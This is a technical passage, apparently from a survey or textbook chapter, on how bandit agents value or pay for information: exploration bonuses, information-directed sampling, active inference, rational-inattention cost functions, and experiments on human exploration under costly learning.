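An agent that can't solve the Bellman equation usually plans only a short way ahead, so it undervalues information. In the running example, the known arm gives a reward of 0.5 and the uncertain arm succeeds with probability 0.8 or 0.2. Suppose δ = 0.99 and the agent's belief that the uncertain arm is good is 0.1. The optimal agent tries that arm because 0.1 is above its threshold of 0.021. But one success would raise the belief only to 0.31, and the known arm would still have the higher expected reward. An agent that considers only how the next result could change its next choice therefore has no reason to try the uncertain arm.

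The knowledge gradient, a widely used rule, values an observation by how much it improves the next choice, multiplied by the number of pulls left. If a single observation can't improve the next choice, the rule gives it no value, however many pulls remain. Russo and Van Roy (2017), in *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling*, give an example in which the rule never tries an arm that may be better, so its regret grows in proportion to the number of pulls.

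A bonus for information can correct the choices of an agent that considers only the next pull. The agent adds a fixed amount for each bit it expects to learn. The table shows the bonus per bit that gives this agent the same threshold as the optimal agent.

| Discount factor δ | Optimal threshold | Bonus per bit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.394 | 0.24 |
| 0.9 | 0.160 | 1.32 |
| 0.99 | 0.021 | 11.5 |

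With the right bonus, the short-sighted agent makes the optimal choice at every belief. A penalty would make it explore even less than it already does. But the right bonus depends heavily on how long the problem lasts, and finding it here required solving the problem exactly.

### Paying for information with regret

Information-directed sampling, which Russo and Van Roy propose, doesn't need a bonus chosen in advance. Let Δ be the payoff that the agent expects to lose on the next pull, relative to the best arm, and let g be the information it expects to gain about which arm is best. The agent chooses its action probabilities to minimise the information ratio,

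Ψ = Δ² / g.

It never needs to mix more than two arms. In the example, suppose the agent picks the uncertain arm with probability x. Picking the wrong arm loses 0.3, and only the uncertain arm gives information, so

Ψ = 0.09 [p(1−x) + (1−p)x]² / (x I(p)).

The best probability x of trying the uncertain arm is p/(1−2p) when p is below one third, and 1 otherwise. At p = 0.1, the agent tries the uncertain arm 12.5% of the time, compared with 10% under Thompson sampling.

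When the agent randomizes between the two arms, it acts as if each bit of information earned a bonus just large enough to make the arms equally attractive. This bonus is 0.99 per bit at p = 0.2 and 2.3 at p = 0.1. It keeps rising as p falls, so the agent never gives up the uncertain arm permanently. Randomness is essential because, as Russo and Van Roy point out, a deterministic rule based only on the current belief must either abandon the uncertain arm at some belief or pull it for ever. For some priors, the regret of such a rule grows in proportion to time.

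Information-directed sampling can also use an arm that is certain not to be the best. In one example, exactly one of K arms pays 1 and the rest pay 0. An extra arm pays 1/(2θ), where θ is the good arm's index, from 1 to K. The extra arm therefore never pays more than 1/2, but one pull identifies the good arm. Thompson sampling never pulls the extra arm, because it has no chance of being the best. With K = 100, Thompson sampling tries 49.5 wrong arms on average before it finds the good one. Information-directed sampling pulls the extra arm once and loses less than 1 in total compared with always pulling the good arm.

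Rewarding every kind of information can be wasteful. Suppose a website can show a customer any selection from 100 products, and the customer picks a favourite from the selection. The site receives a payoff of 1 if this is the customer's favourite overall, 1/2 if it is the second favourite, and so on. Showing everything is always best, so the site has nothing useful to learn. But once the first display has revealed the favourite, hiding that product would reveal the second favourite. At 0.2 per nat, the bonus for this information is 0.92, while the payoff falls by only 0.5, so the site would choose the worse display. Information-directed sampling counts only information about the best action, and the site already knows the best action.

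### From the ratio to a bound on regret

The argument that limited regret for easier learning targets also works when the target is the best arm. The loss on pull t is √(Ψ_t g_t), and the total information gained can't exceed H(A*), the entropy of the agent's initial belief about which arm is best. If Ψ_t never exceeds Ψ, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives, over T pulls,

regret ≤ √(Ψ T H(A*)).

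This holds for any policy, but information-directed sampling makes the ratio Ψ_t as small as possible on each pull, so any limit on Ψ_t for Thompson sampling applies here too. With ten arms and payoffs between 0 and 1, one such limit is 5. If each arm is equally likely to be best, regret over 1,000 pulls is then at most about 107.

Hirling and colleagues extend the bound to discounted problems by changing the measure of information. They replace g_t with

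I_t = H_t − δE[H_{t+1}],

where H_t is the entropy of the belief before pull t. The discounted sum of these terms is exactly H_0, whatever the policy, and the same argument gives

regret ≤ √(Ψ H_0 / (1−δ)).

They also vary the balance between payoff and information by minimising Δ^{1/(1−α)} / I. At α = 1/2 this is the squared loss divided by the information, Δ²/I. At α = 0 it is Δ/I, which gives information more weight. As α approaches 1, the agent becomes greedy.

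### Comparison with the exact optimum

When the two coins are equally informative, the denominator is the same for both, so every version of the rule picks the coin that looks better. Hirling and colleagues find that this is also the optimal policy.

With one fair coin, the rule explores too little. The choice α = 0 reportedly comes closer to the optimal threshold than α = 1/2, with regret that grows at the same logarithmic rate as the optimal policy's. The running example shows the size of the shortfall.

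| Lowest p for trying the uncertain coin | δ = 0.9 | δ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal policy | 0.160 | 0.021 |
| α = 0 | 0.231 | 0.047 |
| α = 1/2, some of the time | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| α = 1/2, every time | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Greedy | 0.50 | 0.50 |

With the discounted measure, even the fair coin gets some credit, because I_t includes a share of the remaining uncertainty. The agent can therefore abandon the uncertain coin permanently, unlike an agent that uses the original ratio.

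When both coins give information but one gives more, α = 1/2 is still too greedy, and it performs worse as the difference between the coins grows. With α = 0, the agent explores too little for some pairs of coins and too much for others, and is nearly optimal in a band between them. This band shrinks as δ rises from 0.99 to 0.999. No single α is best everywhere. Hirling and colleagues attribute this to the rule looking only one pull ahead, which makes it respond to δ differently from the Bellman equation. A better-designed bonus therefore reduces the error from short planning but doesn't eliminate it.

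### The disputed sign in active inference

In active inference, a theory of perception and action associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, an agent represents the observations it wants as probable. Let w(y) be the probability of observation y in the future the agent wants. The payoff from observing y is then ln w(y). If success is 20 times as probable as failure under w, for example, success is worth about 3 nats more.

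For perception, the theory uses the λ = 1 version of the earlier objective for revising beliefs, with its sign reversed so that lower values are better. This variational free energy is the misfit to the evidence plus the divergence of the posterior from the prior. For planning, the agent has to average over observations that it hasn't yet made. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, compare two ways to do this:

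free energy of the future = −E[ln w(y | s)] + E[D(posterior‖prior)]

expected free energy = −E[ln w(y)] − E[D(posterior‖prior)]

Here s is the hidden state, such as whether an arm is good, and the expected divergence is the information gain. Minimising the free energy of the future therefore penalises an agent for gaining information, while minimising the expected free energy, the version in common use, rewards the agent for it. Millidge and colleagues argue that the free energy of the future is the natural extension of the perceptual objective. The free energy of the future is an upper limit on how improbable the observations are under w, so reducing it pushes that improbability down. The expected free energy is normally a lower limit, so reducing it gives no such guarantee. They conclude that the information bonus doesn't follow from minimising free energy and has to be added.

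Whether information is rewarded or penalized makes a large difference to an agent that looks one pull ahead. If a success is worth 3 nats more than a failure, the agent switches from the fair coin to the uncertain one at p = 0.40 with the bonus, 0.50 with neither, and 0.60 with the penalty.

The dispute is also partly about what to count as payoff, because the two formulas describe the agent's preferences differently, one through w(y | s) and the other through w(y). If both use the same description and the agent's beliefs are exact, they still differ by the information gain, but one of them has no net information term. When the preferences concern observations alone, the free energy of the future reduces to −E[ln w(y)], which neither rewards nor penalises information, and the expected free energy adds a bonus for it. When the preferences are built into w(y | s), the expected free energy is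 neutral and the free energy of the future adds a penalty.

In *Active inference and artificial reasoning*, Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2025) penalize information in perception and reward it in planning. The agent interprets data by looking for the belief closest to its prior that explains them, but it plans by looking for data that will change its beliefs. These aims are compatible. A scientist, for example, can choose a revealing experiment and still conclude no more than the results support. Friston and colleagues justify the planning objective by combining Bayesian decision theory with optimal experimental design, which chooses experiments by how much they reveal.

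This defence explains how one agent can use both signs, but it doesn't show that information should count on top of payoff. Bayesian decision theory already values information for improving later choices, so adding a bonus would make an agent that plans far enough ahead count it twice. Friston and colleagues also argue that information-seeking can't come from maximising a value function of states, because it depends on the agent's beliefs. That is true when the states describe only the outside world. In a Bayesian bandit, however, the state is the agent's belief, and solving the Bellman equation produces exploration without a bonus.

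Kenny (2026), in *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles*, finds a problem in the usual derivation of the expected free energy. The derivation treats the agent's belief about the hidden states as the same before and after the observation, and treats the agent's model as the product of that later belief and the probabilities of the observations. Together, these approximations make states and observations independent, so the information gain in the result should be zero. Without them, Kenny gets the divergence of the predicted states from the agent's model plus the entropy of the predicted observations, with no separate bonus for information. Kenny proposes minimising only the divergence, for both perception and action. This tends to increase information gain but isn't guaranteed to, and Kenny leaves it to future experiments to determine the practical value of the entropy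 term.

Millidge and colleagues propose another objective, the divergence between the future the agent predicts and the one it wants. They expect it to produce the same information-seeking as the expected free energy. But if the agent's beliefs are exact and its preferences concern only observations, the information bonus cancels against part of the other term. This leaves −E[ln w(y)] minus the entropy of the observations, which rewards the agent for unpredictable observations. (Kenny derives the same result but writes the entropy of the states where the entropy of the observations belongs.) A fair coin would earn 1 bit per toss even though the agent learns nothing from it, while the uncertain coin at p = 0.4 would earn 0.99, so the agent has no reason to prefer the coin it could learn about.

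### When the bonus does not reward learning

Viteri and colleagues study this kind of failure in a fuller version of their alarm example. A display shows a random colour and a digit that depends on which button the agent presses, but it turns off permanently if the agent asks at the start whether the alarm will ever ring. The agent already knows how the display works, so it learns nothing from watching it, and it can hear the alarm whether the display is on or off.

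Several well-known bonuses lead the agent to keep the display and skip the question. A bonus for rarely seen observations does this whenever the agent counts at least 64 steps. Rewards for surprising observations and for being able to influence future observations do it at every discount factor below 1. The agent gets the first two bonuses from randomness it already understands, and the third from its control over the displayed digit. But a discounted reward for information gain still leads it to ask the question.

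Undiscounted information gain has a stronger guarantee. If the number of possible worlds is finite and the prior gives each of them a positive probability, a strictly more informative policy always has a higher total information gain. Viteri and colleagues count one policy as more informative than another if its results, suitably randomised, can reproduce the other's in every possible world, but not the reverse. The guarantee doesn't cover the alarm example, because the alarm could ring after infinitely many different delays. Discounting can also weaken the guarantee. At δ = 0.4, an agent would rather have one bit now than two bits on the next step.

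Other measures of how far beliefs move can reward a less informative policy even in a finite problem. Viteri and colleagues consider an agent in one of sixteen equally likely worlds, each described by four bits. The agent can see all four bits at once, or only three of them, one at a time. The table gives the total undiscounted reward.

| Reward for each update | Four bits at once | Three bits in stages |
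|---|---|---|
| Information gain, in bits | 4 | 3 |
| Sum of squared changes in probability | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| Hellinger movement | 1.50 | 1.76 |
| Sum of absolute changes in probability | 1.88 | 3 |

Hellinger movement is the sum of squared changes in the square roots of the probabilities, while absolute movement is the sum of absolute changes in the probabilities themselves. The first bit doubles the probability of eight worlds from 1/16 to 1/8 and reduces the other eight to zero, for a total absolute movement of 1. Each later bit also adds 1. Seeing everything at once produces a total of only 1.88, because one world's probability rises by 15/16 and the others fall by 15/16 combined. The agent therefore earns more by learning slowly, even though it learns less. Both Hellinger and absolute movement favour learning in stages whenever δ is at least 0.9. Information gain avoids this problem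 because the gains from the stages add up to the gain from seeing everything at once.

Viteri and colleagues study only rewards, so the effects of a penalty described here are an inference. A penalty on surprise would continue forever, even when the agent knows the odds. Each toss of a fair coin would incur 1 bit, while a coin known to win 80% of the time would incur an average of 0.722 bits. The agent would therefore have a reason to avoid unpredictable arms even after it had nothing left to learn about them. A penalty on information gain stops growing once the agent is certain of the odds.

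A penalty on absolute changes would favour learning in large jumps. Suppose an agent at even odds pulls the uncertain arm twice. If it reads the results one at a time, its expected total change in belief is 0.98, but if it reads them together, the total is 0.60. The penalty would therefore give the agent a reason to leave the first result unread if it could, even though that result might help it choose the second pull. With information gain, the total is 0.460 bits either way.

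A per-bit penalty also reverses the guarantee for undiscounted information gain. If two policies have the same expected payoff and one is strictly more informative, the agent always picks the less informative one. This is reasonable if gathering information uses up something valuable, but it would be a mistake if the designer introduced the penalty for another reason and had no objection to the agent learning.

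### When a bonus and a penalty are compatible

An agent may need both a bonus to correct for planning too few steps ahead and a penalty to account for its use of a resource such as attention. In the running example with δ = 0.9, the one-pull agent needs a bonus of 1.32 per bit to match the optimal policy. If there is also an attention penalty of 0.1 per bit and the agent can't avoid observing the result, the optimal threshold rises from 0.160 to 0.172. The one-pull agent then needs a net bonus of about 1.20 per bit to match it. This net bonus falls to zero only when the attention penalty reaches about 2 per bit, where the optimal agent also stops exploring below even odds.

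The right combination of bonus and charge depends on how the agent plans. An agent that solves the Bellman equation needs no bonus but should still be charged for attention. A bonus of 0.1 per bit would lower its threshold from 0.160 to about 0.15, so it would keep exploring after exploration had stopped being worthwhile. Unlike a short-sighted agent, the clairvoyant in an information relaxation makes too much use of the future, and a charge corrects that planning error.

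An observer can't always tell from an agent's choices whether it has a bonus or a penalty for information. Starting from even odds with δ = 0.9, an agent that uses information-directed sampling with α = 0 and an agent that plans optimally under a penalty of 0.35 per bit both give up the uncertain coin as soon as losses outnumber wins by one.

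## Which measure of information should be charged

Most of the charges in the earlier examples were per bit, so the charge for an arm changed from pull to pull. The usual uncertain arm has a success rate of 0.8 if it is good and 0.2 if it is bad. At even odds, a pull yields 0.278 bits. Once successes lead failures by four, the agent is 99.6% sure that the arm is good, and the next pull yields only 0.005 bits. At 0.1 per bit, the charge falls from 0.028 to 0.0005, although the agent still just pulls the arm and reads the result.

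The usual justification for charging mutual information comes from coding. Mutual information is roughly the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to describe what an agent has learned under the best possible code, which can give expected results short descriptions. But Bloedel and Zhong (2020) point out in *The Cost of Optimally Acquired Information* that this justification relies on handling many independent copies of the same problem together and averaging over them. A bandit agent can't do this with the pulls of one arm, because it needs each result before it chooses the next pull. Reading a single success or failure takes one yes-or-no question, however sure the agent was beforehand.

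### Charging for the experiment itself

Since Abraham Wald's work, statistical decision theory has attached the cost to the experiment instead. Treating a hundred patients costs the same whether the doctor is hopeful or doubtful. *Experimental Cost of Information* (Denti, Marinacci and Rustichini, 2021) proves that no list of such costs can produce the entropy charge unless every experiment is free. An experiment has the same cost at every prior, but its entropy charge shrinks towards zero as the prior approaches certainty. Letting the agent run several experiments in sequence doesn't remove the conflict.

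Their remedy keeps entropy but calculates it from a fixed reference prior, whatever the agent actually believes. With even odds as the reference, every pull of the arm counts as 0.278 bits. Two pulls bought together count as 0.460 bits, though, so the agent gets a discount for buying in bulk. Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz (2018), in *The Cost of Information*, rule out such discounts. They require two independent experiments to cost the sum of their separate costs, and an experiment that works only half the time to cost half as much. (A weaker condition, which Bordoli and Iijima (2025) use in *Convex Cost of Information via Statistical Divergence*, allows the discount.) The formula of Pomatto and colleagues is

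cost = Σ_{s,s′} β(s, s′) D(P_s ‖ P_{s′}),

where P_s is the distribution of results in state s, and the weights β determine how expensive it is to tell each pair of states apart. For the arm, the divergence is 1.2 bits in both directions at every belief, so every pull costs the same. The table sets this cost equal to the entropy charge at even odds.

| Successes minus failures | Belief that the arm is good | Entropy charge for the next pull, at 0.1 per bit | Experiment-based cost of the next pull |
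|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.0278 | 0.0278 |
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.0182 | 0.0278 |
| 2 | 0.941 | 0.0065 | 0.0278 |
| 3 | 0.985 | 0.0018 | 0.0278 |
| 4 | 0.996 | 0.0005 | 0.0278 |

The two measures can also rank pulls in opposite orders. A weaker arm, with possible success rates of 0.6 and 0.4, yields 0.029 bits at even odds. The stronger arm yields only 0.018 bits to an agent that is 98.5% sure of it, so its entropy charge is lower. With equal weights, the formula of Pomatto and colleagues charges about ten times as much for a pull of the stronger arm, whatever the agent believes.

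If the agent can't avoid the charge, a flat cost discourages exploration more than an entropy charge does. In the choice between the uncertain coin and the fair coin at δ = 0.9, the threshold for tossing the uncertain coin is 0.160 without a charge, 0.172 with an entropy charge of 0.1 per bit, and 0.187 with a flat cost of 0.0278 per toss. The flat cost lowers the Gittins index at even odds by its full amount, from 0.704 to 0.676, while the entropy charge lowers it to 0.694. Over a thousand undiscounted pulls, the entropy charges add up to at most 0.1 and the flat costs to 27.8. A flat cost above 0.3 per toss would make the agent give up a coin it knew was good, because that coin's chance of winning is only 0.3 higher than the fair coin's. An entropy charge can't do this because it is zero once the agent is certain.

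In games, a charge that disappears when a player is certain can leave the outcome undetermined. Denti and colleagues discuss economist Doron Ravid's bargaining game, in which a buyer must make an effort to understand the seller's offer. If the buyer is certain which price the seller will ask, an entropy charge makes checking free. The buyer can then accept that price and reject every other, which gives the seller a reason to ask for it. Any price up to the value of the good can be the outcome. When the cost is attached to the experiment, checking isn't free and the predictions are much sharper. *Flexible Learning via Noise Reduction* (2025) also gets a unique outcome, by basing the cost on the process that generates the noise in what the buyer sees.

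An entropy charge likewise lets a bandit agent monitor an arm it is confident in at almost no penalty. This is plausible for a doctor who glances at a routine test result, but not for the laboratory that runs the test.

### Other measures of certainty

Caplin, Dean and Leahy (2017), in *Rationally Inattentive Behavior*, define a wider family, called posterior-separable costs, by replacing entropy with other functions of the agent's belief. A strictly convex function T measures how certain the agent is, and the cost of an experiment is the expected increase in certainty:

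cost = E[T(posterior)] − T(prior).

If T is the same function at every prior, the cost is uniformly posterior-separable. Setting T to negative entropy gives the usual charge per bit. In a two-state example, an agent starts at even odds, then has a 1/4 chance of becoming 80% sure of the first state and a 3/4 chance of becoming 40% sure of it. This reduces expected entropy by 0.091 bits. If T is instead the negative of the variance, −p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the first state, the cost is 0.25 − 0.22 = 0.03.

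Another choice is T(p) = (2p − 1) log₂[p/(1 − p)], which uses the log odds and rises without limit as the agent approaches certainty. The table shows the penalty for the next pull of the usual arm under each measure, as a percentage of the penalty at even odds.

| Belief that the arm is good | Variance | Entropy | Log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.500 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.800 | 47 | 66 | 100 |
| 0.941 | 7 | 23 | 100 |
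| 0.985 | 0.6 | 6.5 | 100 |

A posterior-separable cost can therefore shrink as the agent becomes more certain or, for this arm, stay constant like an experiment-based cost. Under all three measures, the undiscounted total equals the difference between the measure's values at the start and the end. Variance and entropy are finite at certainty, so their totals are limited. The log-odds total has no such limit and, for this arm, is proportional to the number of pulls.

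*Posterior-Separable Costs and Menu Preferences* (De Oliveira and Mensch, 2026) identifies two conditions on an agent's preferences that imply a posterior-separable cost. The first is that every set of options has an "ignorance equivalent", a single option that is worth as much as the whole set with learning and that adds no value when included in the set. For the earlier agent, which had to match one of two equally likely states and expected 0.620 after the charge, the ignorance equivalent is a sure payoff of 0.620. The second condition is that if two groups of extra options each add no value to a set, then adding both groups together also adds no value.

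### When learning can be split into steps

A drug company can answer a question with one large trial, or with a small trial followed by another if necessary. Bloedel and Zhong argue that a cost function should allow for this. If doing an inquiry in two steps costs less on average than the function's figure for the whole inquiry, the agent will take the two steps, and the figure for the whole is too high. A cost function C passes this test if

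C(whole | p) ≤ C(first step | p) + E[C(second step | p′)]

for every way of splitting the inquiry, where p′ is the belief after the first step. Bloedel and Zhong call such a cost sequential learning-proof. They prove that the total cost always has this property once the agent has found the cheapest sequence of steps.

A cost that ignores beliefs fails the test. Suppose the agent plans to pull the arm once and then, only if it fails, once more. Under the formula of Pomatto and colleagues with equal weights, this plan costs as much as 1.5 pulls, whatever the agent believes. (The plan's two divergences are 1.44 and 2.16 bits, which add up to 3.6, compared with 2.4 for one pull.) But an agent that is 90% sure the arm is good expects a failure only 26% of the time, so if it pays for each pull as it makes it, it expects to pay for only 1.26 pulls. An agent that is 90% sure the arm is bad expects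 to pay for 1.74 pulls if it can buy only single pulls. The cost of the plan therefore depends on the prior even though the cost of a pull does not. Bloedel and Zhong prove more generally that, under suitable regularity conditions, no sequential learning-proof cost is independent of the prior unless all learning is free.

This is consistent with Denti and colleagues, who accept that sequential learning can make the total cost depend on the prior. They object to a cost that vanishes as the agent becomes sure, whereas the expected cost in the example stays between 1.2 and 1.8 pulls.

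Every uniformly posterior-separable cost passes the test, because splitting an inquiry never changes its total, and under fairly mild smoothness conditions these are the only costs that pass. Entropy and the log-odds measure both qualify, but Bloedel and Zhong recommend them for different purposes. Like Sims, they reserve mutual information for processing information that is already available, where an agent can freely ignore distinctions that don't matter. For producing new information, such as the result of a pull, they propose Total Information, which stays the same however the agent splits or combines its experiments. With two states and symmetric weights, Total Information is the log-odds measure.

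Bloedel and Zhong show that only when there are exactly two states can a total information cost be uniformly posterior-separable and also arise from steps whose cost does not depend on beliefs. An arm that is either good or bad meets this condition. If the success rate could take many values, someone who wants the cost of each pull to be independent of beliefs has to accept a total cost more complicated than a uniformly posterior-separable one.

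### How the cost affects the timing of learning

Bloedel and Zhong also show that the total cost of learning can be uniformly posterior-separable only if the agent minimizes it by learning in many tiny steps. Many real inquiries have a set-up cost, so splitting them into tiny steps raises the total. In Barilla's model of a changing world, each inquiry has a fixed cost, so an agent that keeps learning does so in bursts. Each inquiry leaves the agent with one of the same two beliefs, and it inquires again when its certainty has faded to a threshold.

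Suppose those beliefs are 0.9 and 0.1, the thresholds are 0.7 and 0.3, and the state switches in either direction at a rate of 0.05 per period. The agent's belief takes about seven periods to fall from 0.9 to 0.7, and the next inquiry restores it to 0.9 three times out of four. Greater volatility does not always lead to more frequent inquiries, because there is more to learn but the information also goes out of date sooner. As the fixed cost approaches zero, the agent stops waiting between inquiries, but its belief still moves in jumps. It continually acquires just enough information to maintain its certainty, until a rare piece of news moves it to the other belief.

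An investor in a bandit problem who pays a fixed cost each time they open statements might similarly let several accumulate and read them together. But they would lose the chance to switch after the first bad result, which limits how long it is worth waiting.

The cost can also affect what kind of news an agent looks for. The agent in Moscarini and Smith's model pays a convex cost for the number of observations and learns gradually. *The Indirect Cost of Information* (Zhong, 2018) instead makes the cost convex in the information acquired each day and lets the agent choose its signals freely. An impatient agent then looks for infrequent but informative news, so its belief moves in occasional jumps.

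In *Optimal Dynamic Allocation of Attention* (Che and Mierendorff, 2018), an agent divides a fixed amount of attention between two sources. Each source can prove one state and otherwise provides no news. The cost of using a source doesn't depend on the agent's belief, but the best source does. An agent that is nearly certain acts at once. A fairly certain agent looks for proof that it is wrong, and if it finds none, it becomes more certain and soon acts. When the cost of learning is low enough, an agent with a more moderate belief looks for proof of the state it considers likelier. If it finds none, it becomes less certain, until it divides its attention equally and waits for proof.

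Choosing between these searches means trading speed against accuracy. Suppose an agent is 80% sure of one state, and proof arrives at a rate of one per period if the agent is looking for proof of the true state. If it looks for contrary proof and acts once it is 95% sure, it takes 1.4 periods on average and makes a mistake 4.2% of the time. Looking for supporting proof takes 1.7 periods on average and never leads to a mistake. Accuracy therefore depends on the agent's initial belief, unlike in the single-choice problem with an entropy charge, where the initial belief doesn't affect accuracy as long as the agent learns at all.

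According to Che and Mierendorff, the bandit literature has no equivalent of the search for contrary proof. A bandit agent can collect payoffs while it learns, and each of its sources of information is tied to a particular arm. But if the agent can also read about the arms, a similar search becomes possible. For example, a doctor could prescribe a promising drug while checking reports for a side effect that would rule it out.

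### Experiments with red and blue balls

Dean and Neligh (2018), in *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, tested the entropy charge on students in New York. Each question showed 100 red and blue balls on a screen, and the payoffs depended on how many were red. There was no time limit and no fee for looking, so the main deterrent to working out the number was the effort it took.

Their first experiment tested whether attention responds to the available options. Twenty-eight students chose between a safe option worth 50 points and another worth slightly more if there were 51 red balls but less if there were 49. Each point gave a 1% chance of winning $20. The experimenters then added a third option, worth 100 points with 49 red balls and nothing with 51, which gave the students more reason to find out how many balls were red. When there were 51 red balls, they chose the second option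 56% of the time, up from 28% before the third was added. An agent with a fixed source of information can't become more likely to choose an old option because a new one is available.

In the second experiment, 52 students had to judge whether there were 49 or 51 red balls, with a reward of 5, 40, 70 or 95 points for a correct answer. Each point now gave a 1% chance of winning $40, and each student faced every reward 50 times. Average accuracy rose from 67% at the lowest reward to 75% at the highest. For 81% of the students, Dean and Neligh found no significant conflict with the general theory that people weigh payoffs against some cost of information.

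The entropy charge fits these averages badly because it makes the log odds of a correct answer proportional to the reward. Under this charge, an agent that is right 67% of the time for 5 points would be right more than 99.99% of the time for 95. An agent that is right 75% of the time for 95 points would be right only 51% of the time for 5.

Averaging people with different costs can make the response look flatter than any one person's, so the individual results are important. Across 221 comparisons of a student's accuracy at two rewards, the response was significantly slower than predicted in 66 and significantly faster in 8. The other 147 did not differ significantly from the prediction. But *Rational Inattention Lecture 5* (Dean, 2022) reports that when only the lowest and highest rewards are compared, 44% of students responded too slowly and 19% too quickly.

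Two alternatives fit the averages much better. One raises the number of bits to a power, estimated at 4.2, so doubling the information multiplies the cost by about 19. The other replaces entropy with a generalised measure that rises very steeply near certainty. They fit this experiment about equally well, but Bloedel and Zhong's argument counts against the power cost. Under that cost, learning the same amount in ten equal steps would cost about 1/1,700 as much, and the students were free to look in steps. The generalised measure is uniformly posterior-separable, so splitting the learning into steps does not reduce its cost.

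In a bandit, the charge for each pull would rise under the generalised measure as the agent became more certain, whereas an entropy charge would fall. The estimates shouldn't be extrapolated far beyond the data. They imply that 80% accuracy would be worthwhile only for a reward of more than 1,000 points, although 100 points guarantee the prize. Some students were right almost every time even at the lowest reward, so the steepness may partly come from averaging very different people.

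The entropy charge also ignores how similar two states look. In another experiment, 23 students judged whether more than 50 balls were red, when the number of red balls could take between 8 and 20 different values. Numbers with the same correct answer had the same payoffs, so an entropy charge implies equal accuracy for all of them. Accuracy instead rose by about 3 percentage points for each ball further from 50.

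When an agent learns by pulling arms, similar states already take more pulls to tell apart. To go from even odds to 90% certainty, the agent needs one pull if the possible success rates are 0.9 and 0.1, but about 2,200 on average if they are 0.51 and 0.49. The total entropy charge is 0.531 bits in both cases, whereas a flat charge per pull adds up to about 2,200 times as much in the second case. For research that doesn't involve pulling arms, the weights in Pomatto and colleagues' formula can raise the charge for distinguishing similar states.

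Dean and Neligh's remaining experiment is the most relevant to a bandit because it varied the students' initial beliefs. Fifty-four students had to tell 47 red balls from 53 for a $10 reward, knowing that the probability of 47 was 0.5, 0.6, 0.75 or 0.85. The entropy charge and every other uniformly posterior-separable cost predict that the agent ends with one of the same two beliefs from any prior between them, and learns nothing from a more extreme prior.

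The results partly supported this. Of the students whose answers at even odds implied that they should stop learning at a higher prior, only about 30% always chose the more likely answer. Among those who should have kept learning, between 0% and 13% did. Those who should clearly have kept learning ended with roughly the predicted beliefs, and only one of six comparisons showed a significant difference at the 10% level. Dean and Neligh note that some students could appear to violate the prediction because some screens were harder than others, so these results may understate how well the prediction held.

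If people do the same in a bandit, some will keep gathering information about an arm after they should stop according to the theory. But each screen in the experiment was a new problem, whereas a bandit agent keeps learning about the same arms. So the experiment can't show whether the penalty on learning starts afresh with each pull or rises with everything the agent has already learned about an arm.

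## What people do when learning is costly

Psychologists who run bandit experiments with people distinguish two kinds of exploration. In directed exploration, a person picks an arm because they know little about it. In random exploration, their choices vary by chance, as under a softmax rule. Penalizing learning should make directed exploration rarer, while penalizing departures from habit should make people repeat familiar choices whether or not they have anything left to learn.

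### Learning rules of limited length

Binz and Schulz (2022), in *Modeling Human Exploration Through Resource-Rational Reinforcement Learning*, limit the learning rule itself. They train a recurrent neural network on many bandit problems of the same type. The network takes the latest choice and reward as input and outputs a probability of choosing each arm. Without a limit, it learns to approximate the Bayes-optimal policy. To limit it, they replace each fixed weight with a probability distribution, then maximise total reward while keeping the KL divergence of these distributions from a fixed prior below a cap. This divergence, which they call the network's description length, is the amount of information needed to store the network.

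The trade-off resembles the one behind tempered beliefs, but the divergence applies to the network's weights instead of its beliefs about the arms. Training sets the weights before the agent meets a new arm, so a short description of them makes the agent a cruder learner but doesn't penalize what it learns about any particular arm.

With a description length of up to about 100 nats, the networks chose noisily based on estimated means, much like a softmax rule. With longer descriptions, they behaved more like Thompson samplers. They also showed directed exploration, a slight preference for the arm they knew less about, but only from about 1,000 nats, so a tight limit on description length leaves only random variation.

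Binz and Schulz compared the networks with 44 people who each played 20 two-armed bandits of ten pulls. They scored the models by the Bayesian information criterion, which combines misfit with a penalty for extra parameters, so lower is better. The networks scored 5,563, and the best rival, a mixture of softmax, an uncertainty bonus and Thompson sampling, scored 6,159. The networks were the best model for 32 of the 44 people. But the difference in scores amounts to only about 0.03 nats per choice over 8,800 choices.

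Binz and Schulz then tested whether changing the networks' description length reproduces changes in people's behavior. In the Iowa Gambling Task, two of the four arms give 100 points on every pull but lose an average of 125 in irregular penalties. The other two give 50 and lose an average of 25. Patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead, keep choosing the first pair and do worse than chance. Networks with short descriptions do the same. Binz and Schulz suggest that the constant gain is easier to estimate than the noisy penalty, so a limited learner attends to the gain. On this account, the patients learn the wrong thing rather than explore too little.

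The other test used 147 people aged 12 to 28, who made four forced choices in each two-armed bandit and then either one or six free ones. Directed exploration is more useful with six choices left, and older participants adjusted theirs more to the number of choices left. The adjustment in random exploration did not change with age. Networks with longer descriptions showed the same pattern, but the effect of description length was about half as large as that of age. Age and brain damage affect many things besides storage capacity, so both comparisons are suggestive at best.

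### Choosing an action for each picture

Gershman and colleagues have tested a different penalty, on policy complexity. As in rational inattention, the best policy under this penalty multiplies the softmax weights by q(a), the overall frequency of each action. In *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression* (Lai and Gershman, 2024), 200 people learned online which of three keys to press for each of three pictures.

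In the first task, one picture appeared 60% of the time and the other two 20% each. The two wrong keys for a rare picture were equally bad, so under an ordinary softmax rule people should press them equally often. Under the policy-complexity rule, they should press each wrong key in proportion to how often they press it overall. Someone who presses the first key three times as often as the third overall should also press it three times as often by mistake when the second picture appears. People did press the more common key more often by mistake, but the effects were small, at 0.25 and 0.15 standard deviations for the two rare pictures.

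In the second task, two of the pictures had two right keys each, one of which was also right for the third picture. Both keys always earned the reward, yet people preferred the shared one. They used simpler policies than in a control condition with one right key per picture, and earned more. In the third task, when Lai and Gershman cut the time allowed for a response from two seconds to one, policy complexity and reward both fell. For the picture with a unique right key, people more often pressed the key that was right for the other two.

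Neither a standard softmax learner nor a model that adds working memory predicts these biases. Both also predict that people with more complex policies respond faster, but they responded more slowly in every task, with correlations between policy complexity and response time of 0.51 to 0.67. The policy-complexity models scored too similarly to show which was right. Most people earned less than the best reward possible at their level of complexity.

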